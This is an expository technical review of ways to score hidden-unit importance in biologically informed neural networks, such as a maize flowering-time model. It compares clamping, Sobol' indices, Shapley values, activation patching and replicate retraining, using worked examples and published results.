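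Clamping a unit at many values shows more of its effect than clamping it at two. In *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) describe the standard procedure for model inputs, which works equally well for hidden units. The analyst replaces a variable with a constant in every sample, averages the predictions, repeats this for a range of constants and plots the averages as a partial dependence curve. The maize score uses two points on such a curve. Greenwell and colleagues score a variable by the standard deviation of the whole curve, reasoning that a flat curve means little influence. In a model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, the top three predictors were the same by their score as by the model's built-in measure, but two of them swapped places.

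This score is about 1.41 for the a² example, so it detects the curvature. For the first example it gives 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, the same as clamping, because the curve for c is flat. Greenwell and colleagues acknowledge that partial dependence can mislead when interactions are substantial. As a remedy, they cite *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013), which draws a separate curve for each sample. For c, these curves would be straight lines with slopes of 3d, some rising and some falling, so they would show the effects that cancel out in the average.

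To find which units interact, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) uses the fact that if two variables do not interact, their joint partial dependence is the sum of their separate ones (after centring each at zero). For c and d, the separate curves are both flat. But clamping both units at 1 gives a mean prediction of 3, and clamping them at 1 and −1 gives −3, so the whole effect is an interaction. A thousand genes form 499,500 pairs, so it would make sense to start with genes that have large per-plant scores.

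### When the clamping score is adequate

The maize score is always at least half the gap between ŷ₊ and ŷ₋, because the distances from ŷ₀ to these two points add up to at least the distance between them. A unit therefore gets a clearly positive score whenever the average prediction differs clearly between its high and low settings. This happens if raising the unit moves the prediction in the same direction in every plant and by a reasonable amount between the two settings. The response can be a straight line, an S-shaped curve or a curve that levels off, and other genes can change the size of the effect as long as they do not reverse it.

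Suppose d in the first example has a mean of 1 instead of 0. Raising c now delays flowering in most plants, and c scores 3, ahead of a. However, d still scores 0 even though it is part of the same interaction, because its effect is 3c, which is positive in half of the plants and negative in the other half.

Effects probably rarely cancel exactly in real data. More often, an interacting gene probably scores lower than it should but above zero. For flowering time, where many genes have small, mostly additive effects, a better score may not change the top of the ranking much. The lower ranks are less certain, and a low score is weak evidence that a gene does not affect the network's predictions.

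### Derivatives, variance shares and zeros

In the first example, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to a, b, c and d are 2, 0.5, 3d and 3c. Averaging these with their signs gives 2, 0.5, 0 and 0, the same failure as the clamping score. Averaging their absolute values gives 2, 0.5, 2.39 and 2.39. To compare units with other scales, each derivative must be multiplied by its unit's standard deviation. Even then, the derivative can miss a large effect when a response has levelled off. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example in which a hidden unit equals 2x and the output equals the unit's value up to a maximum of 1. At x = 1 the unit is at 2, so the derivative is 0, even though setting the unit to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

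Variance-based methods ask what share of the variation in the output comes from each unit. Puy and colleagues define two such shares, known as Sobol' indices. The first-order index of unit j is

S_j = Var( E[ŷ | u_j] ) / Var(ŷ).

To compute it, the analyst fixes u_j at one value, averages the prediction over all the other units, and finds how much this average varies as u_j takes its different values. The total index is

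T_j = E( Var[ŷ | all units except u_j] ) / Var(ŷ).

*Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) explains T_j as the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if one knew all the other factors exactly. T_j includes the unit's own effect and every interaction involving the unit.

In the first example, the first-order indices are 0.30 for a, 0.02 for b, and 0 for c and d. The total indices are 0.30, 0.02, 0.68 and 0.68. They add up to more than 1 because the interaction between c and d is counted once for each. A unit's total index minus its first-order index, 0.68 for c, is the share of the variance that comes from interactions involving that unit, but it does not show which other units are involved. A complete breakdown would show this, but Puy and colleagues note that 10 inputs already produce 1,023 separate terms. For the a² example, both indices are 1. These definitions assume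 that the units vary independently, which is doubtful for neighbouring genes.

The total index is more similar to clamping than it looks from its formula. One common estimator replaces a plant's value of u_j with one drawn at random from the unit's distribution, then squares the resulting change in the prediction. T_j is half the average of these squares, divided by the variance of the predictions. The main differences from the maize score are that the replacement values vary and that the changes are squared before they are averaged, so opposite changes cannot cancel.

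Precision is the main practical difficulty. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) used between 128 and 65,536 samples on a tiny network, and the indices converged only gradually. Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, used 8,192 samples for each of the 16 weights and biases in a small network. Their indices were stable to within about 0.001, and each run took ten minutes. When they added a hidden unit that could not affect the output in the range they studied, its three parameters correctly had total indices of 0.

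The same experiment shows how much the size of the perturbation matters. Ochnio and de Angelis let every parameter vary by 1 in either direction. Four outgoing weights, with values of −13, −5, 5 and 13, had total indices of at most 0.02, probably because a change of 1 is small for weights of that size. Unless analysts set the ranges by a common standard, such as the standard deviation, the ranking partly depends on which ranges they choose.

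Sensitivity estimates for larger networks will contain some noise. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) estimated first-order indices for 10,696 network weights from existing data and kept the 209 that stood out from the noise. Their indices added up to 0.96. A looser threshold gave a sum of 1.14, but exact first-order indices of independent inputs cannot add up to more than 1, so some of that total must have been noise. A ranking of a thousand genes from a few hundred plants would face a similar problem, and small differences low in the list would mean little. *MS-BACO* (2018) had already applied variance shares to hidden units, using total effects to estimate how much each hidden neuron contributed to a classification task.

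The crudest perturbation is to set a unit to zero. In the first example, zeroing any one of the four units leaves the mean prediction unchanged, so a score based on the mean would be 0 for all of them. The average absolute changes in the prediction per plant are 1.60, 0.40, 1.91 and 1.91. Mozer and Smolensky's relevance score would rank the units by the increase in mean squared error, which is 4, 0.25, 9 and 9 if the outcomes equal the predictions plus unrelated noise.

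Zero also has no special meaning for a hidden unit, since training can shift the unit's values and the next layer can undo the shift. If a were 10 higher in every plant, the predictions could stay the same, but setting a to zero would change the mean by 20 days. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) avoids this by replacing a unit's output with its mean, which blocks the information the unit carries but preserves the average signal to the next layer.

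The results for the two constructed examples are as follows, with perturbations of one standard deviation where the score requires a size:

| Score | a | b | c and d (each) | Second example, a² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping, change in the mean prediction | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamping, average absolute change per plant | 2.33 | 0.58 | 2.79 | 0.97 |
| Shifting, change in the mean prediction | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
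| Standard deviation of the partial dependence curve | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Average absolute derivative | 2 | 0.5 | 2.39 | 1.60 |
| First-order Sobol' index | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 |
| Total Sobol' index | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Setting to zero, change in the mean prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Setting to zero, average absolute change per plant | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.91 | 1 |

### Scores based on weights and shared credit

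Many biologically informed networks use scores that do not perturb anything. In *Phenotype prediction using biologically interpretable neural networks on multi-cohort multi-omics data*, van Hilten, van Rooij and colleagues (2024) multiply the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output. They score a hidden unit by summing the products for all paths through it and dividing by the total for its layer. In blood data from 2,940 people, this identified *GPR15* and *AHRR*, two genes with well-documented links to smoking, as important for predicting who smoked. The method assumes that large weights mean large effects, which Mozer and Smolensky had already shown to be unreliable. The assumption is more reasonable in van Hilten and colleagues' simplest networks, where each gene has one connection to the output and an L1 penalty shrinks unhelpful weights, than in the maize design,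 where each gene feeds 128 further units. The product can also differ between networks with identical predictions. For example, a network could compute 3cd as 0.75(c + d)² − 0.75(c − d)², which gives c a weight product of 1.5 over the two paths. Doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four leaves every prediction unchanged but halves the product to 0.75. A variant by Olden and co-workers, which Greenwell and colleagues describe, keeps the signs of the weights so that opposing paths can cancel, but it still does not account for the activation curves.

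Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT divide the difference between two predictions, one for the sample and one for a baseline input such as a black image. Integrated gradients moves the input gradually from the baseline to the sample and adds up the derivatives along the way. Conductance, the version for hidden units that Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced, gives unit j the credit

C_j = ∫₀¹ (∂ŷ/∂u_j) · (du_j/dα) dα,

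where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the sample. The credits for all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the two predictions, as long as every path to the output passes through that layer. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) derives the equivalence between this quantity and integrated gradients applied directly to the hidden layer. DeepLIFT also starts from a reference input, but instead of following a path it compares each unit's value with its reference value and passes the difference in the output backwards in proportion. Both methods give the unit with the ceiling a credit of 1, where the derivative gave 0. If the units in the first example move in a straight line from 0 to their values, a receives 2a, b receives 0.5b, and c and d receive 1.5cd each. The average absolute credits are 1.60, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.95, so a ranks first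 because c and d have to share. The main assumption is that the baseline is meaningful. A black image is a plausible "no information" input, but no plant has blank DNA, and coding every SNP as zero simply describes a plant with one particular letter at each position. One convenience, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes, is that the calculation extends to groups of units. This would suit a network such as DCell, which gives each biological process several hidden units.

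Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint reward among players. Ghorbani and Zou treat hidden units as players and the network's performance as the reward. With V(S) for the performance when only the units in set S are active and all the others are fixed at their means, unit j among k units receives

φ_j = (1/k) · Σ_S [ V(S with j) − V(S) ] / C(k − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over all sets S without j, and C(k − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size. In words, this is the average improvement from adding the unit to a set of the others. If V is the reduction in squared error, the four units in the first example receive 4, 0.25, 4.5 and 4.5, because c is worth 9 when d is active and nothing when it is not. Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to the 17,216 filters of an image classifier (a filter is a group of hidden units that detects one pattern across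 the image). Removing the top 10 cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters made no difference. Computing the values exactly is impossible for networks of this size, so they sampled random orders and concentrated on filters that might belong among the top 100. The method assumes that a network with many units fixed at their means still behaves sensibly, although training never prepared it for that. It also assumes that equal sharing is the right way to treat an interaction. That is a convention rather than a fact about the network, and an analyst looking for interacting genes may prefer the total index, which gives c and d full credit for their joint effect.

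### Matching the score to the question

Each score in the first example measures something different about the same network, so no single one is correct. For choosing genes to investigate, the most useful addition to the maize procedure would probably be the average absolute change per plant, because it takes almost no extra computation and can identify genes that the current score misses.

| Question | Score to use | Main caution |
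|---|---|---|
| How far does the average prediction move when the unit is high or low? | Clamping, change in the mean prediction | Opposite effects in different samples cancel |
| How far do individual predictions move? | Clamping, average absolute change per sample | Does not separate the unit's own effect from interactions |
| Does the response have a peak or a plateau? | Partial dependence curve, with separate curves for each sample | The average curve can hide interactions |
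| How does the prediction respond to a tiny change? | Average absolute derivative times the unit's standard deviation | Misses effects where the response has levelled off |
| What share of the variation comes from the unit alone? | First-order Sobol' index | Assumes independent units |
| What share involves the unit in any way? | Total Sobol' index | Assumes independent units and does not identify the partners |
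| Do two particular units interact? | Clamping both, compared with the sum of their separate effects | Many pairs to test |
| How much does accuracy depend on the unit? | Replacing the unit with its mean and measuring the error | Requires true outcomes |
| How should units share the credit for the network's performance? | Shapley values | Slow, and splits interactions by convention |
| Which units account for one sample's prediction? | Conductance or DeepLIFT | Depends on the baseline input |
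| Which genes have large weights in a network with one connection per gene? | Products of weights | Ignores the spread of the units and the activation curves |

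## Choosing the replacement value when units depend on one another

The units in the constructed examples varied independently, but units for real genes are correlated because neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together and related maize lines share variants. Clamping one gene's unit while leaving the others at their recorded values can therefore produce a combination that no plant has. Training did not include such combinations, so the network's predictions for them may reveal little about how it makes predictions for real plants.

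### A combination that no plant has

Suppose units a and b are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of 0.9. Clamping a at 1 gives some plants a combination of values that would almost never occur, even though about one plant in six has an a of at least 1. Among plants with b = −1, a averages −0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so a value of 1 is 4.4 standard deviations above their mean. Only about one such plant in 150,000 would reach it, and the maize data contain 693 lines. About a sixth of plants have a b of −1 or lower, and clamping sets a to 1 for them too.

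These two networks would agree on practically every real plant:

ŷ = a + b
ŷ = a + b + 10·max(0, a − b − 2)

The extra term is zero unless a exceeds b by more than 2, which would happen in about four plants in a million. In the first network, a and b both have a clamping score of 1. In the second, a scores 1.41 and b scores 0.59, because clamping a to a high value or b to a low one activates the extra term in about a sixth of the plants. An analyst would rank a far above b because of a term that is zero for every plant in the data. A penalty on large weights would discourage a term this steep, but removing it would not reduce the prediction error.

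### What each replacement value measures

Researchers who study language and image models face the same choice. They call removing a component's contribution "ablation" and giving the component its value from another input "activation patching". Hidden units in these models usually have no names before training. One way to get names is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature based on the inputs that activate it. Changing a labelled feature is much like clamping a gene's unit, except that the label comes after training.

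The table below lists several replacement values for unit a. The last column gives the share of plants whose new value of a is more than four standard deviations from the value expected given b. In real plants, that share is 0.006%.

| Replacement for a | Question it answers | Implausible plants |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the unit outputs nothing? | 5% if the unit's mean is 0, all if its mean is 10 |
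| Mean | How much do predictions depend on differences in this unit between plants? | 5% |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | Where does the average prediction go when the unit is high? | 21% |
| Mean plus two standard deviations | The same, for a very high value | 61% |
| Own value plus one standard deviation | How does each plant's prediction respond to a rise? | 4% |
| Value from a random other plant | How much does it matter that the plant has its own value? | 19% |
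| Value drawn conditionally on b | What does the unit add to the information in b? | 0.006% |

Zero has no special meaning for a hidden unit, and setting one to zero can disturb the rest of the network. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, warns that patching can create unnatural activations, particularly with the library's zero ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut language models down to the components that one task needs. It had to keep more of the model to preserve performance when it replaced the removed components with zeros. This is probably because all components read from and add to a shared running total, so zeroing an irrelevant one can disturb a later one that matters.

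The mean, which Ghorbani and Zou used, is usually less extreme, but it still fails for plants in which b is far from average. The mean may also be a value the unit never takes, for example if the unit is always close to either −1 or 1.

Setting a unit to a high or low value shows the direction of its effect, which setting it to the mean does not. The risk grows with distance from the mean, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. Shifting each plant's own value is safer than clamping at the same distance, because it preserves most of the relation between a and b. In the second network above, shifting by one standard deviation gives a score of 1.01 for a and 0.99 for b, almost the same tie as in the first network. The shift of 0.2 standard deviations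 that Chen and colleagues used in their arthritis network would be safer still, but it can miss effects that appear only with larger shifts.

A value from another plant is always one that the unit really takes, but combining it with the other units' values can give a state that never occurs. Grant and colleagues prove this for states that fill a disc of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both real states, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. They extend the result to every case where the range of one unit depends on the value of another, which means every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

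Researchers who work on language models reduce the problem by taking the replacement value from a sample that closely matches the original. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower and a nearly identical one about the Colosseum. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Doing the same with plants would require two lines that differ at one gene's SNPs and almost nowhere else, and a varied collection of 693 lines is unlikely to contain many such pairs.

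Drawing a conditionally on b keeps the states realistic, but it understates the importance of units that share information. In the first network, replacing a with its value from a random plant changes the prediction by 1.13 on average, while replacing it with a conditional draw changes the prediction by 0.49. If the correlation were 0.99, the conditional figure would be 0.16, and both units would look unimportant even though the network gives each a weight of 1. With only 693 lines, estimating how one gene's unit varies given a thousand others would also require strong assumptions.

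Another option is to let b change with a, so that setting a to 1 also moves b to 0.9. The score for a then includes b's effect on the prediction. If the network computed ŷ = b, a would still score 0.9 even though the network does not use it.

### Experiments that compare replacements

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how much the choice of replacement value matters in the language model GPT-2 small. The model had to complete prompts in which two people go somewhere and one of them gives something away, by naming the other person. They distinguish two ways a replacement can harm predictions. "Deletion" is the loss of the component's information about the prompt. "Spoofing" is the damage from the new value itself, which may cause the model to process the prompt as if it were a different one, or put later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

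To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. For the median component, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as a value from a random prompt, and 33.0% as much as the mean. All of these replacements completely remove the component's information about the prompt, so the excess damage must be spoofing. By that reckoning, about 89% of a typical component's zero-ablation score comes from spoofing rather than from the loss of the information it carried.

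The rankings differed less than the effect sizes. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from carefully matched prompts, which they consider the best of the earlier methods where suitable pairs exist. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero, 0.825 for the mean, 0.828 for random prompts and 0.907 for their constant. An analyst who needs only a ranking might therefore do about equally well with the mean or a random sample, but zero is a worse choice. Matched prompts are an imperfect standard, however, because their replacement values, like conditional draws, still depend on the original prompt and may reveal useful information about it.

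Even with the same pair of prompts, the ranking can depend on which prompt the model runs on and which supplies the replacement value. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) scored attention heads, the components that move information between words, in both directions. They put each head's value from an altered prompt into the normal run, then put its normal value into the altered run. When the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the naming task, with altered prompts that contained no repeated name, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

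They trace the gap to interactions between the head and the rest of the model. They prove that it is at most the product of three quantities: how far the head's output moves, how far everything that bypasses the head moves, and how sharply the later layers' response curves. If the later layers respond linearly, the gap is zero however far the outputs move. This bound is a good argument for using small perturbations, at least as a check on larger ones.

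### When an unrealistic state misleads

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common interventions push activations from their natural distribution, and all three pushed them further than chance differences between natural samples. In the intervention that involved sparse autoencoders, rebuilding a layer's activity from the autoencoder's features moved the activations away from the natural distribution before anyone edited a feature, so using labelled features introduces some distortion even without an edit.

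An unrealistic hidden state gives the same prediction as a realistic one if later layers ignore the direction in which it is unusual. It causes harm when it activates a route that real samples never use. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which samples of class A get a score of 0.25 or 0.5 and samples of class B get 0. Adding the average difference between the classes to the two B samples raised their scores to 0.5 and 0.25, matching those of class A. However, the 0.5 came entirely from a hidden unit that is off for every natural sample, so the match is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

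In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether analysts can detect such cases. They added hidden routes to four language models. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Switching the routes off showed which interventions had succeeded only because of them.

Distance from real states was a poor way to detect misleading successes. Liu and Chen scored each method by the chance that it rated a misleading success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. Two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about pronouns, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. On the pronoun task, the misleading successes were often closer to real states than the genuine ones, possibly because a small change was enough to trigger a hidden route.

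A check on later layers worked better. It records each later unit's normal range, forces the unit back into that range after the intervention, and measures how much of the effect disappears. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden route drove individual units out of range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual. Moving the later activity towards nearby natural states before applying the ranges helped in most of those cases, but failed on the pronoun task in one model.

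In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. This is only partly reassuring, because the same test detected 80% to 94% of the planted routes that pushed units out of range but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations. Clamping at one standard deviation keeps a gene's unit well within its own range, so unusual combinations are probably the bigger concern for the maize ranking.

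Searching for the most effective intervention increases the risk. When Liu and Chen trained an intervention to produce the desired answer on the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted out-of-range routes. The maize procedure avoids this added risk because it involves no such search.

### Later layers that compensate

A component can also score low because other parts of the network make up for its removal. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that when researchers remove attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input.

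In the naming task, some heads in GPT-2 small, called Name Movers, copy the correct name to the output. Earlier work found backup heads that matter more when the Name Movers are removed. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured effects on the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect names. One backup head contributed 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after they removed the Name Movers. Another changed from −0.36 to 0.24. A ranking from the intact model would place the first near the middle and list the second as harmful.

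Removal can underrate the main components too. Removing one Name Mover from the normal run lowered the gap by only 0.29, but restoring it alone in the altered run raised the gap by 2.58. It ranked twelfth by removal and first by restoration. Compensation, however, does not explain every such difference. Three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were present.

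Sudden removal can also overstate a component's role. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing properly when researchers briefly silence one brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden change disturbs downstream circuits, so the immediate loss of song overstates the region's own role.

In the maize networks, the gene units are side by side, and the analyst holds all but one at their recorded values, so changing one gene's unit doesn't affect the others. Redundancy can still arise in the final network, for instance if the prediction levels off once either of two genes is active. In layered designs such as DCell and P-NET, the network recomputes the units for broader pathways after a narrower one changes, so the problem is closer to the one in language models.

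### Perturbing pairs and groups

Perturbing two units together can reveal redundancy that separate scores miss. Suppose units a and b are both on, and the prediction is 5 if at least one of them is on and 0 otherwise. Switching off either unit changes nothing, but switching off both lowers the prediction by 5. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, recommend a contrast between four predictions:

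T = ŷ(both changed) − ŷ(only a changed) − ŷ(only b changed) + ŷ(neither changed).

For the redundant pair, T = 0 − 5 − 5 + 5 = −5. If the prediction were 5 only when both units are on, T would be 0 − 0 − 0 + 5 = 5. If the two effects simply add up, T is 0.

Kadu and colleagues applied this to pairs of heads in the naming task, where one head influences a later Name Mover. In a typical run, T was 2.62% of the Name Mover's usual effect, although the largest value was 17.4%. When they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, the values were also small, but the comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive, and they treat the result as exploratory. Their result does not contradict the large interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found, because Kadu and colleagues fixed the output of both heads, so the Name Mover could not respond to the change in the earlier one.

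Group effects can be much harder to predict than pair effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 heads of the known naming circuit lowered the gap between the names by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Separate scores for each head could not have predicted this, because the other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is present but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is removed.

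Neuroscientists have used the same logic. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers silenced a region of the cortex on one or both sides of the brain in mice preparing a movement. The normal pattern of activity quickly returned when one side was silenced, but had not returned by the end of the waiting period when both were. Each side could apparently restore the other, which the researchers could not have established by silencing only one side.

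The effect of removing a group of units should be compared with the effect of removing random groups of the same size, because removing many units at once may do damage whichever ones they are. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, zeroed 140 channels of an image model that responded to visual illusions (a channel is the output of one filter). This cut the illusion signal in a later layer by 43.8%, compared with an average of 4.7% for 500 random sets of 140 channels. The 43.8% figure is probably too high, because they chose the channels using the same 35 images on which they measured the effect. When they chose the channels without using the test image, the median reduction was 21.8%. The signal also barely reached the output. Zeroing the illusion channels in that later layer changed the final image less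 than zeroing random ones did, so a score based on the prediction would have ranked them low.

For correlated units, a joint perturbation can also be more realistic than a separate one. In the two networks from the start of this section, setting both a and b to 1 gives a combination close to that of many real plants. Both networks then predict 2, and both predict −2 when the units are at −1. The separate scores for a and b differ between the networks, but the pair has a score of 2 in both. For neighbouring genes whose units are nearly interchangeable, the data may support only a single score for the group.

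The number of combinations to test rises quickly with the number of units. A thousand genes form half a million pairs and 166 million groups of three. Kadu and colleagues show how much experiments miss when they change one unit at a time from a single starting sample. A cubic formula in two units has 10 coefficients, and with linear connections these experiments can determine only 7 independent combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five units, 71.4% remain undetermined. The maize procedure does better because it starts from many plants with different values of the other units, but it can cover only a small fraction of the combinations.

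Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider an exact search over groups intractable for current language models. For maize, a practical compromise would be to group genes in advance if they share SNPs or their units are strongly correlated.

### Checks an analyst can run

The analyst can start by measuring how far each perturbed plant is from its nearest real plants, compared with the usual distances between real plants. Given Liu and Chen's results, a small distance does not show that a score is reliable, but a large one is a reason to look further. The analyst can then recompute the score using only the plants whose perturbed state is plausible. In the second network, leaving out plants with b below −1 when a is clamped at 1 removes nearly all of the extra term. The final maize network has only 128 hidden units, so it would also take little computation to force them back into their normal ranges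 and see how much of each score remains.

Varying the size of the perturbation is just as easy. In the first network, the score per standard deviation is always 1 for both units. In the second, it depends on the setting:

| Clamping distance in standard deviations | Score of a, per standard deviation | Score of b, per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

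At two standard deviations, b scores 1.00 in both networks only because the score averages absolute changes. In the second network, the average prediction rises by about 2 whether the analyst clamps b high or low.

A curved response can also make the score per standard deviation depend on the distance, so the change may indicate a problem but does not establish its cause. Shifting helps to separate the two explanations here because it gives almost equal scores for a and b at one standard deviation, while clamping does not.

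Comparisons between methods should use the same range of values. When Kadu and colleagues compared joint with separate perturbations over unequal ranges, joint perturbation appeared to detect something less well in 105 of 185 runs. After they matched the ranges, this happened in only 9 runs.

The analyst can rank the genes three times, by clamping each gene to its mean, shifting its value, and substituting values from random plants, then compare the top of each list. If a gene stays near the top in all three, its rank probably does not depend on one kind of unrealistic state. If it drops sharply under shifting compared with clamping, the analyst should inspect the plants that contributed most to its score before a laboratory spends money on it.

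## Repeating the training and correcting for the wiring

Most of the checks so far concern one trained network. A second network with the same design and data but different random starting weights can predict equally well and still yield a different ranking of the units. Comparing such replicates shows how much of a ranking comes from chance in training, but not how much comes from the wiring, since they all share the same wiring.

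### Two units with the same signal

Suppose units A and B always have the same value u, with a standard deviation of 1, and the correct prediction is 2u. A final layer that computes w_A·u + w_B·u is right whenever the two weights add up to 2. One training run might end with weights of 1.8 and 0.2, and another with 0.5 and 1.5. A's clamping score would be 1.8 in the first network and 0.5 in the second. Because the weights add up to 2, B's score is lower when A's is higher, so their scores are negatively correlated across many runs.

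Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, found this pattern in a simulation. The hidden units in their networks stand for proteins that carry signals or control genes, and the inputs are gene expression levels in single cells. They calculated an importance weight for each unit from the trained weights on its connections, without clamping anything. In a small simulated network without redundancy, the importance weights matched the signal they had built in. When they gave the network two redundant units, those units' importance weights had a correlation of −0.79 across training runs.

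They repaired this with dropout, which sets a random selection of units to zero at each training step. In the usual version, training also scales up the remaining units by 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of units dropped, so that the average signal stays the same. For the two units above, this adds an average error of

p/(1 − p) · (w_A² + w_B²).

With a dropout probability of p = 0.1, the extra error is 0.44 if one unit has all the weight and 0.22 if each has a weight of 1. Dropout therefore favours an equal split, as does an L2 penalty. In Fortelny and Bock's simulation, dropout changed the correlation between the two units from −0.79 to 0.99.

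Dropout also helped with real data. Fortelny and Bock trained networks to tell whether a T cell, a type of immune cell, had been stimulated through its receptor. The median correlation between the importance weights of two replicates was 0.737 without dropout and 0.912 with 10% dropout. Accuracy hardly changed, with the median AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, going from 0.984 to 0.982. They also applied dropout to the inputs, because without it a unit fed by one informative gene could receive as much weight as a unit fed by several.

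Dropout makes the ranking more consistent but spreads the credit over more units. If five units carry the same signal, each gets about a fifth of the weight and may rank below a less important unit that has no duplicates. Averaging over replicates has the same effect. Suppose unit A's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, unit B's score is 2 minus A's, and a third unit, C, always scores 1.2. Either A or B ranks first in 80% of the networks, yet C ranks first on average because A and B both average 1. Clamping A and B together avoids this because the pair scores 2 in every network.

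Selby and colleagues describe another remedy, pruning, which deletes redundant units and connections. One pruned model, ParsVNN, had up to 90% fewer genes and predicted better on five datasets. But a shorter list can seem more conclusive than it is, because chance may determine which of two interchangeable units is kept.

### Retraining P-NET and DTox

The published importance scores for P-NET, the prostate cancer network, came from a single training run. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, reproduced that run and trained the network 50 more times on the same data from 1,013 patients, changing only the random seed. The new networks predicted about as well as the original. A seed has no biological meaning, so there is no reason to prefer the published scores to those from any other run.

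Like the original study, they scored units with DeepLIFT rather than by clamping. Many units had similar scores across replicates, but a significant number did not. In layers 5 and 6, the original network's top unit ranked second in the replicates. This is a small drop, and P-NET's scores were broadly reproducible, but readers of the original ranking could not tell which units were stable.

DTox was much less stable. This network predicts whether a chemical is toxic from the proteins it is likely to bind, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained it on 500 compounds, also with 50 new seeds. The correlations between replicates ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. At −0.98, the units with the highest scores in one network have the lowest in the other. A sign flip inside the network could cause this reversal if the scores carry a sign, and the absolute scores might then agree much better. Such flips don't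 affect clamping scores, but those scores are just as vulnerable to redundancy.

Few researchers were making these checks. Among 25 models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only the one by van Hilten and colleagues came with replicates, and only the DTox developers had compared their scores with scores from shuffled labels. Limited computing power does not seem a good reason to skip the checks, at least for networks of this size, since the P-NET retraining ran on a laptop.

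Later work has found similar instability with other designs. Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise influenza infection in human lung cells from proteins, lipids and other small molecules in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*. They scored the inputs with SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values. Some molecules ranked near the top in one run and below the median in another. On the simpler of their two datasets, which had only 60 samples, every run classified the held-out samples perfectly, so many sets of molecules would probably do equally well.

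If the runs differed only in which molecule they ranked highly within the same pathway, pathway rankings should be more stable than molecule rankings. Claborne and colleagues tested this by mapping the molecules to Gene Ontology terms, and the top ten terms also tended to differ between runs. This is evidence against the idea that grouping inputs into pathways will remove the instability, but it does not directly test biologically informed designs because the networks had no pathway units.

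da Costa Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration, Pathway Activity Inference*, did study named units. They trained 2,560 networks on breast cancer data, 256 at each of ten dropout levels from 0 to 90%. Each network compresses a tumour's measurements into one number per pathway and then reconstructs the measurements from those numbers. Dropout made the pathway values more consistent between networks, as in Fortelny and Bock's work, but too much of it could reduce performance on later tasks such as identifying the cancer subtype. At 90%, only about five pathways were active at a time.

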